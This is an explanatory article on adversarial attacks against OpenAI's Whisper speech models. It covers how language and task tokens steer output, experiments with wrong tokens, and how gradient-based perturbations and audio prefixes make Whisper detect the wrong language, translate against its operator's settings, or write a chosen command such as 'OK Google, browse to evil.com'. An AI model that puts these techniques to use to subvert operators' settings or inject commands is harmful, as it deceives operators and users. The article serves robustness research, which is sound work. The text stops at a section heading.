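# Adversarial Control of Language Identification and Task Selection in Multilingual Speech Models

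## How Whisper is told the language and the task

A multilingual speech model uses one neural network to turn recorded speech in many languages into text, and often to translate it as well. Whisper, a family of such models that OpenAI released in September 2022, covers 99 languages and can either transcribe speech in the language spoken or translate it into English. The model needs an instruction along with the audio, because the same French recording could correctly produce either French or English text. Whisper receives this instruction as a few special symbols placed before the words it writes.

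Researchers have found that small, deliberate changes to the audio can make Whisper identify the wrong language, or translate speech when the operator (the person or program that runs the model and chooses its settings) asked for a transcript. The two failures can look alike in the output, but they happen differently because the language and task symbols come from different sources.

### The encoder and the decoder

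In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a standard design, the encoder-decoder Transformer, for Whisper. A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each position draw on information from other positions. Whisper uses two in a row. The encoder converts sound into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder converts those vectors into text.

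Whisper takes in sound as 30-second segments of a waveform with 16,000 samples per second. The software first converts each segment to a spectrogram, a table of how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 columns in all. Two small layers at the start of the encoder halve that to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each, and a stack of Transformer blocks then processes the sequence. The encoder and decoder each have 4 blocks in the smallest model, which has 39 million parameters, and 32 in the largest, which has 1.55 billion.

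The decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(next token | tokens so far, X)

Here X stands for the encoder's vectors, which represent the sound and influence the choice of every token. The tokens so far include the instruction.

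### The decoder prompt

Radford and colleagues added special tokens that do not represent words to Whisper's ordinary vocabulary. A short sequence of these tokens, called the decoder prompt, comes before the text.

| Position | What the token marks | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | The beginning of the transcript | The software always writes it |
| Language token | Which of 99 languages the speaker uses | The operator names it, or the model predicts it from the audio |
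| Task token | Transcribe, or translate into English | The operator; the default is to transcribe |
| Timestamp setting | A token here switches time marks off; without it the model adds them | The operator |

The language token specifies the language of the speech, even when the output is in another language. A request to translate a French recording therefore uses the French token and the translate token, and the model outputs English text. If the operator requests timestamps, the model interleaves them with the words, at a resolution of 20 milliseconds. An end token marks the end of the text.

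Text can also precede the start token. During training, Radford and colleagues included the transcript of the preceding segment there with some probability, so that the model could use it to resolve unclear audio. OpenAI's released software processes long recordings in 30-second windows and normally passes the text of earlier windows along as context. If the output for one window is in the wrong language, the model usually receives that text as context for the next window.

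The English-only versions of Whisper have neither a language token nor a task token in their prompts, so what follows concerns the multilingual versions.

### How training gave the tokens their meaning

OpenAI collected about 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet. The model card that OpenAI (2022) published with the code divides it into 438,000 hours of English speech with English text, 126,000 hours of other languages with English text, and 117,000 hours of other languages with text in the same language. (The paper puts the middle figure at 125,000.)

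Software sorted these pairs into transcription and translation, without human annotators. Radford and colleagues ran one automatic detector on the audio to identify the spoken language and another on the text to identify the written one. If the languages matched, the pair became a transcription example. If they differed and the text was English, the pair became a translation example. The team discarded all other pairs. In the training data, the translate token therefore means that a detector identified the speech as non-English and the text was English. This rule would also have mislabeled some pairs. If the detector mistook English speech for Dutch, the pair would have entered the data as a translation from Dutch, although the text was a transcript of the English.

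Training then adjusted the model's parameters on whole sequences, prompt and text together, to make each token more probable given the audio and the tokens before it. In some examples with French audio, the French and transcribe tokens preceded French text, and in others the French and translate tokens preceded English text. Because the task token distinguishes these two groups reliably and little in the audio does, a model that uses the token predicts the text much better than one that ignores it.

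Whisper's language and task tokens affect its output only by changing the probability of each next word. Whisper has no separate translation component for a token to switch on, and no rule restricts the output to one language. In *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, a master's report from the research laboratory NAVER LABS Europe, Palmeira Ferraz (2023) writes out the probability of the next word given the French token and the transcribe token, and concludes that the words will probably be French because French words then have the higher conditional probability. French output isn't guaranteed, because OpenAI's decoding code removes certain symbols and enforces an order on the timestamps but doesn't remove English words when the prompt calls for French ones.

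Of the 243,000 hours of non-English speech in Whisper's training data, 126,000 (52%) were paired with English text, so translation was slightly more common than transcription across those languages combined. The split surely varies from language to language, and these totals don't show what it is for any one of them.

Radford and colleagues excluded only the preceding text from the training objective, so the model learned to predict the special tokens as well as the words. They wanted it to predict the language token so that it could also detect languages. As a result of the same training, the model's scores for the task token contain a learned guess, based on the audio and the language token, about whether a transcript or a translation comes next, but the released software never uses it.

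### How Whisper detects the language

When the operator has not named a language, the software finds one in four steps.

1. The encoder processes a 30-second segment and produces its vectors.
2. The software gives the decoder a single token, the start token, and reads the scores for the token that should come next.
3. It sets the score of everything except the language tokens to minus infinity.
4. It takes the language with the highest remaining score and writes that language's token into the prompt, after the start token.

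The scores also give each language l a probability, which is exp(z(l)) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the languages, where z(l) is the score of language l. Suppose there were only three languages, with scores of 9 for French, 6 for Italian and 5 for Spanish. Their probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Even with French this far ahead, a change in the sound that raised the Italian score by two points and lowered the French score by slightly more than one would make Italian the most probable language.

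The third step throws out the token for "no speech" along with all the ordinary words, so even a silent recording receives a language.

Whisper detects the language with the same encoder and decoder that write the transcript. It takes the decoder's first prediction and restricts it to the language tokens. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) describes a language detection module that runs before transcription and is essentially a classifier. "Classifier" is the more exact description, because the network has no separate module.

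Whisper detects the language from 30 seconds of audio, the length of the training segments described in its paper. The code determines which 30 seconds are used. OpenAI's main transcription function takes the first 30 seconds of the file, padding shorter files to that length, then detects the language once and reuses the result for every later window. In an hour-long recording, the first 30 seconds therefore set the language token for the whole hour, even if the speaker changes language in the second minute. OpenAI also supplies a lower-level function that decodes a single segment and detects the language at each call unless the operator has set it. Two applications built on the same model can therefore differ in how much of the audio affects the token.

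If the operator names the language, *Whisper* skips detection and writes that language's token straight into the prompt, and nothing in the recording can alter it. OpenAI's documentation page gives the example of adding the option "--language Japanese" for a Japanese file. Palmeira Ferraz fixed both the language token and the task token in this way, so that poor detection of under-represented languages would not affect the results. The operator has to know the language beforehand, and a service that accepts uploads from anywhere often does not.

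### One token predicted, the other set

The operator chooses the task token in the prompt, whatever the audio contains. OpenAI's code inserts the transcribe token unless the operator asks for translation, and it never compares the scores of the two task tokens. Later versions of the code also prevent the model from producing either token while it writes the text.

An attacker who can alter the audio but not the settings therefore faces two different problems. To attack language identification, they only need to make Serbian, say, score higher than French after the start token when the speech is French. The software then writes the Serbian token into the prompt, and the decoder continues from the wrong language token. Olivier and Raj call this the language confusion attack.

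An attacker targeting the task cannot change any token in the prompt, which reads "French, transcribe" both before and during the attack. The altered audio has to make English words more probable than French ones despite that prompt. An adversarial prefix played before the speech does this, making Whisper translate. This is a model-control attack, in which the model does a different task from the one its operator set.

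OpenAI's transcription function reports the language it detects, so an operator who expects French and sees "Serbian" has a warning. After a successful attack on the task, all the settings are still correct, so the operator can detect the attack only from the output text.

### Perturbations, and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model go wrong and usually meant to go unnoticed by people. For speech, it is a second waveform, δ, added to the original waveform x. Two quantities describe the result, the faintness of δ and the damage it does.

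For faintness the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. Olivier and Raj define it as

SNR(δ, x) = 20 · (log₁₀‖x‖ − log₁₀‖δ‖)

where ‖x‖, the norm of x, is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two norms. At 40 dB the logarithms differ by 2, so the speech has 10² = 100 times the norm of the perturbation: if ‖x‖ is 50, ‖δ‖ is 0.5. At 45 dB they differ by 2.25, and 10^2.25 is about 178, which leaves the perturbation 1/178 of the speech's norm. At 35 dB the fraction is about 1/56, and at 0 dB the two are equally strong. Higher numbers mean fainter perturbations, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten.

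The norm is computed over the whole clip, so the ratio is a kind of average. A perturbation at 40 dB could in principle be concentrated mostly in one short stretch and be plainly audible there. Some attacks avoid this by limiting the largest sample magnitude in δ instead of its norm.

Word error rate (WER) measures the damage to a transcript. It is calculated by aligning the output with a correct reference, counting the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and dividing by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "the train leaves at nine" and the output is "a train leaves nine o'clock", one word is substituted, one is deleted and one is inserted, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. For example, a five-word output with every word wrong has a WER of 250% against a two-word reference.

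WER penalises harmless differences in spelling and layout, and Radford and colleagues found that cleaning up the text before scoring could lower the rate by as much as half on some datasets. A weakness that matters more here is that a good translation can score as badly as nonsense. If the correct translation "the train leaves at nine" is scored against the French reference "le train part à neuf heures", only "train" matches, so the WER is five errors over six words, or 83%.

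Olivier and Raj's results on English speech show why faintness and harm need separate measures. They added random noise and computed perturbations to 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 1.6% on the clean recordings. White noise as strong as the speech itself, at 0 dB, raised it to 32.6%. A perturbation computed for each recording raised it to 34.1% at 40 dB, with a hundredth of the noise's norm. The computed perturbations did more harm than the far louder noise in all five sizes of the multilingual model. Whisper's robustness to ordinary noise did not give it comparable protection against computed perturbations.

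Designing an adversarial perturbation takes some knowledge of the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute gradients through the network. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss (a number that is large when the model gives the correct text a low probability) to work out whether slightly raising each sample of the waveform would increase the loss, and by how much. A 30-second segment has 480,000 samples, and the attacker can adjust each one. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence.

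Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to use those gradients. The attacker fixes a budget ε, the largest norm that δ may have. For a target of 40 dB, ε is ‖x‖ divided by 100. Starting from a small or zero δ, the method repeats two moves:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on x + δ and shift δ a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
2. If the norm of δ now exceeds ε, scale δ down until it equals ε. This is the projection.

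Olivier and Raj ran 200 iterations with a step size of ε/10, which took about two minutes per recording for the medium-sized model on one GPU.

That version is untargeted, so any wrong transcript will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output and lowers the loss on it instead of raising the loss on the correct transcript. Forcing an entire chosen sentence takes a lot of computation. Olivier and Raj used a related method with up to 2,000 repetitions, about 25 minutes per recording for the medium model, to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Depending on its size, the multilingual model wrote exactly that for between 53% and 82% of the 17 recordings they tried. The first token was especially hard to change, and they had to double its weight in the loss. Forcing a chosen language means changing only a single token rather than a whole sentence.

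The attacker computes each of these perturbations for a single recording and must have that recording first. A universal perturbation removes this requirement. The attacker applies the same method to the average loss over a collection of recordings, obtains a single δ, and tests it on recordings outside the collection. If it works there, the attacker can reuse it on future speech without further computation. It is usually weaker than a perturbation made for one recording, because the same waveform has to work for every voice and sentence.

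An adversarial prefix is a universal perturbation played before the speech instead of on top of it. Because no speech masks the prefix, SNR is a poor measure of whether a listener would notice it. The relevant limits are its duration and loudness.

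## What a wrong language token does without any attack

The language token in Whisper's prompt can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the audio. An operator may name the wrong language, the model may detect the wrong one, or a recording may contain two languages when the usual prompt names only one. In 2023, two groups deliberately changed the token without altering the recordings. Their results are a baseline for any attack on language identification, because an attacker who gets the Serbian token into the prompt, for example, also gets the effects that token has by itself.

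### Mandarin and English speech with the wrong token

In *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023) left Whisper's weights unchanged and altered only the decoder prompt. For transcription, they used Whisper Large, the original version of the biggest model, and two collections of conversations among Mandarin-English bilinguals. The speakers in ASCEND have various Chinese dialects, and those in SEAME come from Singapore and Malaysia. Many utterances switch language partway (code-switching), but others are entirely in one language. Peng and colleagues transcribed everything once with the Mandarin token and once with the English token, so each single-language utterance had the right token in one run and the wrong one in the other.

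| Speech and token | Errors on ASCEND | Errors on SEAME |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speech, Mandarin token | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Mandarin speech, English token | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| English speech, English token | 31.5% | 33.8% |
| English speech, Mandarin token | 93.1% | 97.4% |

(The rates count wrong characters for Mandarin and wrong words for English.)

A good translation scores about as badly as gibberish, so an error rate above 90% could mean either. When Peng and colleagues read the transcripts, they often found translations, where a speaker had mixed the two languages and Whisper had written the whole utterance in one of them. One SEAME speaker began a sentence in Mandarin and finished it with the English words "very tough question". Whisper wrote it entirely in Mandarin and translated the English words correctly. Another speaker said "then did you realise the performances", and Whisper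 wrote a Mandarin sentence with roughly the same meaning. In both cases the prompt asked for transcription, and Whisper had chosen the language token itself.

Researchers score mixed speech with a mixed error rate, which counts each Mandarin character and each English word as one unit. In the second example, the speaker said six English words and Whisper wrote ten Mandarin characters. That makes six substitutions and four insertions, so the error rate is 10/6, or 167%, even though the translation is passable.

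Other mistakes were not translations. The output for a Mandarin sentence about going to sleep had the English word "sweet" in the middle, probably because the Mandarin word for sleep begins with a similar sound.

### Translating into languages other than English

OpenAI trained Whisper to translate only into English, so a Mandarin translation of English speech was a surprise. Peng and colleagues followed up by trying to make the model translate English speech into several other languages.

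Whisper produced English text when prompted with the Russian token and the translate token, the obvious prompt for Russian output. It did the same when any other language token replaced the Russian one. With the Russian token and the transcribe token, Whisper translated English speech into Russian, although this prompt literally specifies a transcript of Russian speech.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The last column gives the range of scores for systems that other researchers trained on examples of that translation direction.

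| From English into | Whisper version | Translate token | Transcribe token | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Large | 0.4 | 18.1 | 27.2 to 32.4 |
| Russian | Large-v2 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 15.3 to 20.0 |
| French | Large-v2 | 0.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 to 23.1 |

Peng and colleagues raised these scores by limiting the tokens that the decoder could choose. They allowed only Cyrillic tokens for Russian, and only the more frequent tokens in the training text for German and French. The limit explains the 8.8 for Russian in the translate column, because it kept the model from writing English. Without it, the translate prompt produced only English. With the transcribe token, Whisper still translated without the limit, though less well. Larger models generally did better.

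A year later, *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2024) repeated the test for Chinese, with similar results. With the Chinese token, the translate token scored 1.0 because the output was still English, and the transcribe token scored 10.3. Whisper scored 29.1 after training on English speech with Chinese translations. It can therefore translate English speech into Chinese without that training, but poorly.

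These results fit the way OpenAI sorted its training data. In the transcription examples, the speech and text were in the same language, so the language token predicted both equally well, and training did not teach the model to treat the token as describing only the audio. In the translation examples, the output was always English, so the token carried no information about the output language. A wrong language token therefore does much more damage in transcription than in translation.

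English output from French speech doesn't prove that the model has switched tasks. If a transcription prompt contains the English token, Whisper may translate because it writes in the language specified by that token.

### Two language tokens in one prompt

When a recording mixes languages, a single language token is wrong for part of it. Peng and colleagues put both tokens in Whisper's prompt, Mandarin first and then English, followed by the transcribe token. OpenAI had never trained Whisper on such a sequence. The team compared this prompt with automatic detection restricted to Mandarin and English.

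On the SEAME validation recordings, putting both language tokens in the prompt lowered the mixed error rate from 45.3% to 36.9%. On ASCEND, where the prompt included both tokens only when the detector's confidence was 0.9 or less, the rate fell only from 22.1% to 21.3%. Much of the difference between the collections comes from language detection. On purely English utterances in SEAME, the error rate was 85.5% with automatic detection and 33.8% when the prompt always named English. On ASCEND the two rates were almost equal, at 31.8% and 31.5%. Whisper was evidently mistaking much Singaporean and Malaysian English for Mandarin. Peng and colleagues suspected the accent but did not test this. With both tokens, the English error rate on SEAME fell to 44.7%, while the rate on mixed utterances fell only from 43.2% to 38.4%, so the second token seems to have helped largely by reducing the harm from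 wrong detection.

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting OpenAI's Whisper for Speech Recognition*, tried the same idea on Whisper-small, a much smaller model, and it did not carry over well. Both groups reported mixed error rates on the two SEAME test sets, one mostly in Mandarin and the other mostly in English:

| Prompt | Large, mostly Mandarin | Large, mostly English | Small, mostly Mandarin | Small, mostly English |
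|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | 38.2% | 65.0% | 67.8% | 84.9% |
| Mandarin token | – | – | 80.8% | 157.5% |
| English token | – | – | 101.9% | 83.6% |
| Mandarin, then English | 32.7% | 47.6% | 98.8% | 81.2% |
| English, then Mandarin | – | – | 84.0% | 81.3% |

In the small model, using both language tokens helped slightly on the mostly English recordings and clearly hurt on the mostly Mandarin ones. The order of the tokens also mattered, but not consistently. Yang and colleagues also tested ASRU2019, a collection of sentences read aloud in mainland China, mostly in Mandarin. The error rate there was about 33% with the Mandarin token first and about 100% with the English token first, close to the result for the English token alone. On the mostly Mandarin part of SEAME, however, putting English first worked better. A prompt not covered in training can evidently affect a small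 model in ways that are hard to predict.

The 157.5% for the Mandarin token on mostly English speech is what one would expect if the model often translated, since Mandarin translations can have more characters than the English has words. Yang and colleagues did not report how many transcripts were translations, so looping or nonsense may account for part of the figure.

They then fine-tuned Whisper-small on mixed speech from each collection, using one fixed prompt for both training and testing in each run. After this training, all the prompts worked about equally well. Even the Russian token came to stand for mixed Mandarin and English, although nobody in the recordings speaks Russian. The error rates on the SEAME sets were 15.5% and 21.5% with the Russian token, and 14.3% and 20.4% with the English token.

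According to *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a literature review, OpenAI trained Whisper only on recordings in a single language. Peng and colleagues wrote that outsiders cannot know this, which seems right. OpenAI's sorting gave each example one language label, so a recording that mixed languages could have passed through under whichever language the detector chose.

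### Wrong languages and scripts in ordinary use

Whisper Large, Large-v2 and Small are older versions, and OpenAI has since released large-v3. It remains in wide use: Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month, roughly eight times the number for the next open speech model. Zolkepli also wrote that people who work with mixed speech choose Whisper because it copes when the language changes partway through a clip, instead of staying with the language it detected first. This claim rests on practitioners' experience, and Zolkepli did not measure it.

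Measurements published a month later suggest the opposite. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) ran unmodified large-v3 on recordings that switch language once, and let it detect the language. One set had 288 sentences that mix English with another language, read by bilingual speakers. They made the other set, 300 clips of about eight seconds, by joining recordings in two languages.

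- On the read sentences, the word error rate was 16% when Whisper heard each part alone and 26% when it heard both together. Almost all of the increase came from the part that was not in the detected language, which Whisper usually translated.
- On the joined clips, the rate rose from 15% to 54%. The comparison clips joined two speakers of the same language, so the change of speaker cannot explain the rise. Whisper usually left out the part in the other language, and in 218 of 286 clips it wrote nothing at all for it.

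The 286 clips are those in which Whisper detected one of the two languages present. In the other 14, it chose a third language, most often Urdu instead of Hindi.

Whether Whisper drops or translates the speech in the other language may depend on whether the two parts belong to one sentence, as they did in the read set but not in the joined clips. Yanuka and colleagues did not test this directly, but they did check that the token was responsible for the language of the output. By altering the encoder's vectors for speech in a single language, they made Whisper choose a particular wrong language token in 28% of utterances. The transcripts were then in the wrong language, with some translated and others spelling out the original sounds in that language's script. When they restored the correct token but kept the altered vectors, the transcripts returned to the original language with only about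 two more wrong characters per hundred.

Many languages have no correct token. In *SMILE*, Hsu and Lee (2024) tested Whisper large-v2 on 54 languages that lack a token and found a word error rate of 127.6%, compared with 65.3% for 89 languages that have one. The missing tokens can't explain the whole gap, because Whisper also had little or no training on those 54 languages.

Whisper can write in the wrong script even when it is given the correct language token. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, forced the correct token in seven sizes of Whisper and measured the share of output characters that belonged to the language's own script. The share was below 10% in 20 of 70 combinations of model and language. When large-v3 transcribed Malayalam, only 0.8% of the characters were Malayalam. Large-v2 transcribed Bengali speech in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, with a word error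 rate of 113%. Newer or larger models were not always more reliable. For Georgian, the share was 94% in the medium model, 41% in large-v2 and 99.6% in large-v3.

Rahman picked six of the ten languages because he expected trouble there, so 20 in 70 is not an estimate for all 99 languages. His measure is also based only on letters, so Devanagari output from Bengali speech would score the same whether it was a Hindi translation or Bengali words in Hindi spelling. Still, the figures show that an unexpected script is weak evidence of an attack in these languages, and that anyone testing an attack on them needs the model's output on clean speech for comparison.

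Some languages have more than one accepted script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) attributes Whisper's inconsistent choice of script in such languages to training data from the web, where different people write the same spoken language in different scripts. The same language token then covers all of these scripts, and the prompt has no separate token for the script.

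Users can specify the script in the prompt for models that take written instructions. Rahman also tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google DeepMind language model that accepts audio, with a prompt asking for a transcript in the original language of the speech. On Urdu recordings, only 6.5% of the output characters were in the Urdu script, and most were in Devanagari. Naming the language and the script in the prompt raised the Urdu-script share to 97%.

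## Making Whisper detect the wrong language

If an operator leaves Whisper's language setting blank, the audio determines which language token goes into the prompt. Olivier and Raj published an attack on this step in October 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released the model, and revised it in 2023. The attacker picks a wrong language, such as Serbian, and computes a faint perturbation that makes Whisper detect Serbian in a Danish recording. The attacker doesn't choose any text for the transcript, but relies on the decoder making errors when it continues from the Serbian token.

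### How the attack works

In an untargeted attack on a transcript, the attacker raises the loss on the correct text, so they need that text or at least the model's own transcript of the clean recording. For a language confusion attack, they only have to name a language. Write p(l | x) for the probability that Whisper's language detection gives to language l on recording x. For a target language t, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

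−log p(t | x + δ), with ‖δ‖ no larger than the budget ε

The attack again uses projected gradient descent, but each step now moves δ in the direction that lowers the loss, because the attacker wants Whisper to detect one particular language.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the language scores is p(t) − 1 for the target and p(l) for every other language l. In the earlier example, scores of 9 for French, 6 for Italian and 5 for Spanish give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the speech is French and the target is Italian, the gradient is −0.953 for Italian, +0.936 for French and +0.017 for Spanish. A step against the gradient raises the Italian score, lowers the French score by almost as much, and barely changes the Spanish score. If the scores reached 8 for Italian and 7.9 for French, Italian would have a probability of only 51%, but the software would still return it because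 it picks the language with the highest score. The loss would fall from 3.07 to 0.67, and further steps would widen Italian's lead.

How faint the perturbation δ can be depends roughly on the true language's lead over the target, m, which is 3 in the example, and on the gradient g of that lead with respect to the waveform. A small δ can reduce the lead by at most about ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖, so closing it takes a norm of about m/‖g‖. If the speech has a norm of 50, a limit of 45 dB allows δ a norm of 0.28, and the attack works only if ‖g‖ is at least 10.7. At 40 dB, δ can have a norm of 0.5, and a gradient norm of 6 is enough. Recordings with a smaller lead need a smaller perturbation. The calculation assumes that the model is linear near x, which it isn't, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

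Olivier and Raj used 30 steps at 45 dB, compared with 200 steps at 35 and 40 dB for their untargeted attacks. They needed two minutes for 200 iterations on the medium model, so 30 steps would take around 18 seconds per recording, and probably less because the decoder makes one prediction per step instead of processing a whole sentence.

### Seven languages and three targets

Olivier and Raj ran the attack on Whisper medium, the second largest of the five sizes. They took 100 sentences in each of seven languages from Common Voice, a public collection of short sentences that volunteers read aloud. The languages, from most to least training data, were English, Italian, Indonesian, Danish, Czech, Lithuanian and Armenian. They attacked every sentence with English, Tagalog and Serbian as the target languages.

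That makes 21 combinations of source and target language. When both were English, the target was the correct language, and the attack had no effect on the word error rate. In the other 20 combinations, the error rate rose by very different amounts.

The table compares Olivier and Raj's results with the error rates that Radford and colleagues measured for the same model without an attack. For the five languages where Olivier and Raj describe the error rate reached under attack instead of the increase, the last column gives that rate minus the rate without an attack.

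| Language | WER without attack | WER after the attack | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.2% | – | 16 to 60 |
| Italian | 9.4% | – | 16 to 60 |
| Indonesian | 11.6% | 75% or more | at least 63 |
| Danish | 19.3% | 75% or more | at least 56 |
| Czech | 18.8% | 75% or more | at least 56 |
| Lithuanian | 49.4% | above 100% | at least 51 |
| Armenian | 60.1% | above 100% | at least 40 |

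The 16 to 60 points cover English and Italian together, and the 75% applies to the attacked cases Olivier and Raj describe in their text, which may not include every target. They plotted each language's results against its hours of training data and gave only a few of the numbers in writing, so readers have to estimate most of the 21 error rates from a chart.

The unattacked column is also only a rough baseline. Radford and colleagues used the full Common Voice test sets, not these 100 sentences, and their Armenian figure comes from FLEURS, a different collection of read speech. Error rates can differ greatly between the two collections. For Serbian, the medium model's was 85.6% on Common Voice and 44.9% on FLEURS.

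The languages with the least training data had the highest error rates after the attack, but they also had the highest error rates before it, so this ranking alone doesn't show that they are the most vulnerable. *Beyond WER* (2025) confirmed on Common Voice that, without any attack, Whisper's error rate tends to be lower for languages with more training hours, and that the correct piece of a word tends to rank higher among the decoder's candidates for those languages. Error rates after an attack would therefore still be higher for languages with less training data even if the attack added the same number of errors in every language.

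In points, only English and Italian differ clearly from the other languages in the table. The minimum possible rise is lower for Armenian than for Indonesian, but the actual rise for Armenian may be much larger than its minimum.

The languages with less training data do lose more when measured by the share of words that Whisper would otherwise have got right. Whisper normally gets about 91 in 100 Italian words right, so a rise of 16 to 60 points in the error rate means losing between 18% and 66% of them. The loss is at least 69% for Danish and Czech, and at least 72% for Indonesian. Lithuanian and Armenian lose all or nearly all of their correct words, because an error rate above 100% leaves little room for them. These percentages are approximate because inserted words raise the error rate without removing a correct word.

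Armenian is a special case because none of the three target languages uses its alphabet. Once the target's token is in the prompt and the text comes out in Latin or Cyrillic letters, no Armenian word can match the reference, however accurately the model recognizes the speech. An error rate near 100% is then almost automatic. The other six languages use the Latin alphabet, so names and loanwords can still match the reference when the target is English or Tagalog.

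The number of sentences limits how precisely the languages can be compared. If detection flips on about half of the sentences, and each flipped sentence loses nearly all its words, the standard error on 100 sentences is about 5 points and the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. The gap between a rise of 16 points and one of 60 is much larger than that, but a difference of five or ten points between neighbouring languages on the chart could be due to chance.

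### Mixed languages in the output

Olivier and Raj found that the attacked transcripts mixed languages instead of using only the target language. Whisper behaves similarly when it gets a wrong language token with clean audio.

The Serbian token in the prompt makes Serbian words more probable, but the encoder's vectors still represent Danish speech, and the decoder uses both to predict each word.

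The usefulness of the output may also depend on the target language. With English as the target, Whisper could fall back on its translation training. Radford and colleagues measured how well the medium model translates FLEURS speech into English, and its BLEU scores were 28.6 for Danish, 24.1 for Indonesian, 23.6 for Czech, 21.6 for Italian and 9.6 for Lithuanian. An attack on Danish speech with English as the target could therefore produce a readable translation, which would be almost entirely wrong by word error rate. The same attack on Lithuanian would more likely produce something useless. These scores are only a rough guide, because they were measured with the translate token and the correct source language, not with an English token and the transcribe token.

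The Serbian token works differently. The medium model had an error rate of 85.6% on Serbian speech in Common Voice with no attack at all, so with this token the decoder is trying to write a language that it handles badly even when the speaker is Serbian. (Part of that figure may reflect Serbian's two alphabets, because a correct word in the wrong alphabet counts as an error.)

Olivier and Raj don't explain why the damage varies with the target. Three targets are too few to tell, because they differ in several ways at once. English has far more training data than the other two, Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and Tagalog is unrelated to most of the source languages. It might also matter whether the source and target are related, as Czech and Serbian (both Slavic), Danish and English (both Germanic), and Indonesian and Tagalog (both Austronesian) are. Whisper may be easier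 to fool into detecting a related language, but that language's token may also do less harm because the two languages share words. These effects would push the error rate in opposite directions, so the error rate alone cannot separate them.

### How often the detected language changed

Olivier and Raj measured the damage to transcripts. They did not report how often the attack changed the detected language, and this makes their numbers harder to interpret. Suppose the detected language flips for a share q of the sentences. If flipped sentences have an error rate w₁ and the others keep the normal rate w₀, the overall rate is about

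q · w₁ + (1 − q) · w₀

For Italian, w₀ is about 9.4%. If a flipped sentence loses every word (w₁ = 100%), a rise of 60 points means that about 66% of the sentences flipped, and a rise of 16 points means about 18%. If w₁ is only 70%, the same rises mean about 99% and 26%. A 60-point rise could therefore come from an attack that often fails to change the language, or from one that nearly always changes it but does moderate harm.

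When Peng and colleagues put the Mandarin token in the prompt for clean English speech, Whisper Large's error rate rose by 62 points on one collection and 64 on the other. These increases are close to the top of the range for English and Italian in the attack, and far above the bottom. At the lower end, either the perturbation failed to change the detected language of many recordings, or a Tagalog token raises the error rate on English speech much less than a Mandarin one, perhaps because English and Tagalog both use the Latin alphabet. Olivier and Raj's results fit either explanation.

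Anyone could settle this by running Whisper's language detection once on each attacked recording and counting how often the detected language changes. The recordings are in *whisper adversarial examples*, a public dataset on Hugging Face that covers the same seven source languages and three target languages and includes the original audio for comparison. On the dataset's page, Olivier and Raj describe the altered files as ones that Whisper "perceives as" the target language, but they don't give a success rate.

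They also didn't test the attack with the operator specifying the correct language, so the harm could come from two sources. The wrong language token does damage by itself, as the clean-audio experiments showed. But the perturbation also changes the encoder's vectors, which the decoder uses for every word, and this might spoil the transcript even with the correct token.

English speech with English as the target is a weak control for this. The attacker used the same method and budget and the transcripts did not get worse, but the perturbation only had to reinforce a correct decision. A perturbation that pushes English speech toward Serbian has to work against the sound of the speech, and may disturb the vectors in ways that the first kind doesn't.

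Yanuka and colleagues provide more direct evidence by editing the encoder's vectors to change which language Whisper large-v3 chose. They averaged the vectors over many recordings in each of 16 languages and used the differences between the averages to find at most 15 directions along which the languages differ. In the last 11 of the encoder's 32 blocks, they moved a recording's vectors along those directions toward another language, without changing the vectors in any other direction. They tested this on 2,345 recordings in 14 languages that have a Whisper language token.

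| Edit to the vectors | Probability of the true language | Probability of the target language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | – |
| Toward the target | falls by 0.45 | rises by 0.20 |
| Toward a third language | falls by 0.45 | rises by 0.01 |
| Toward the average of all languages | falls by 0.28 | rises by 0.01 |
| Along random directions | falls by 0.01 | unchanged |

The comparison with the third language shows that the edit moves Whisper's prediction in a particular direction and doesn't just lower the model's confidence. The true language's probability fell by 0.45, but only 0.20 of that went to the target, and the rest went to other languages. A gradient-based attack would probably do better, because it directly raises the target's probability on the given recording and recomputes the direction after every step.

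With the correct language token back in the prompt, the edited vectors still gave a nearly normal transcript. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an operator who specifies the language would also undo most of the harm from Olivier and Raj's attack, because Yanuka and colleagues changed only the part of each vector that distinguishes languages, late in the encoder. A perturbation in the audio passes through all 32 blocks, and the attacker's objective doesn't confine its effects to language. If specifying the language restored the transcripts only partly, the remaining errors would measure how much the perturbation harms recognition directly.

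### One perturbation for every recording

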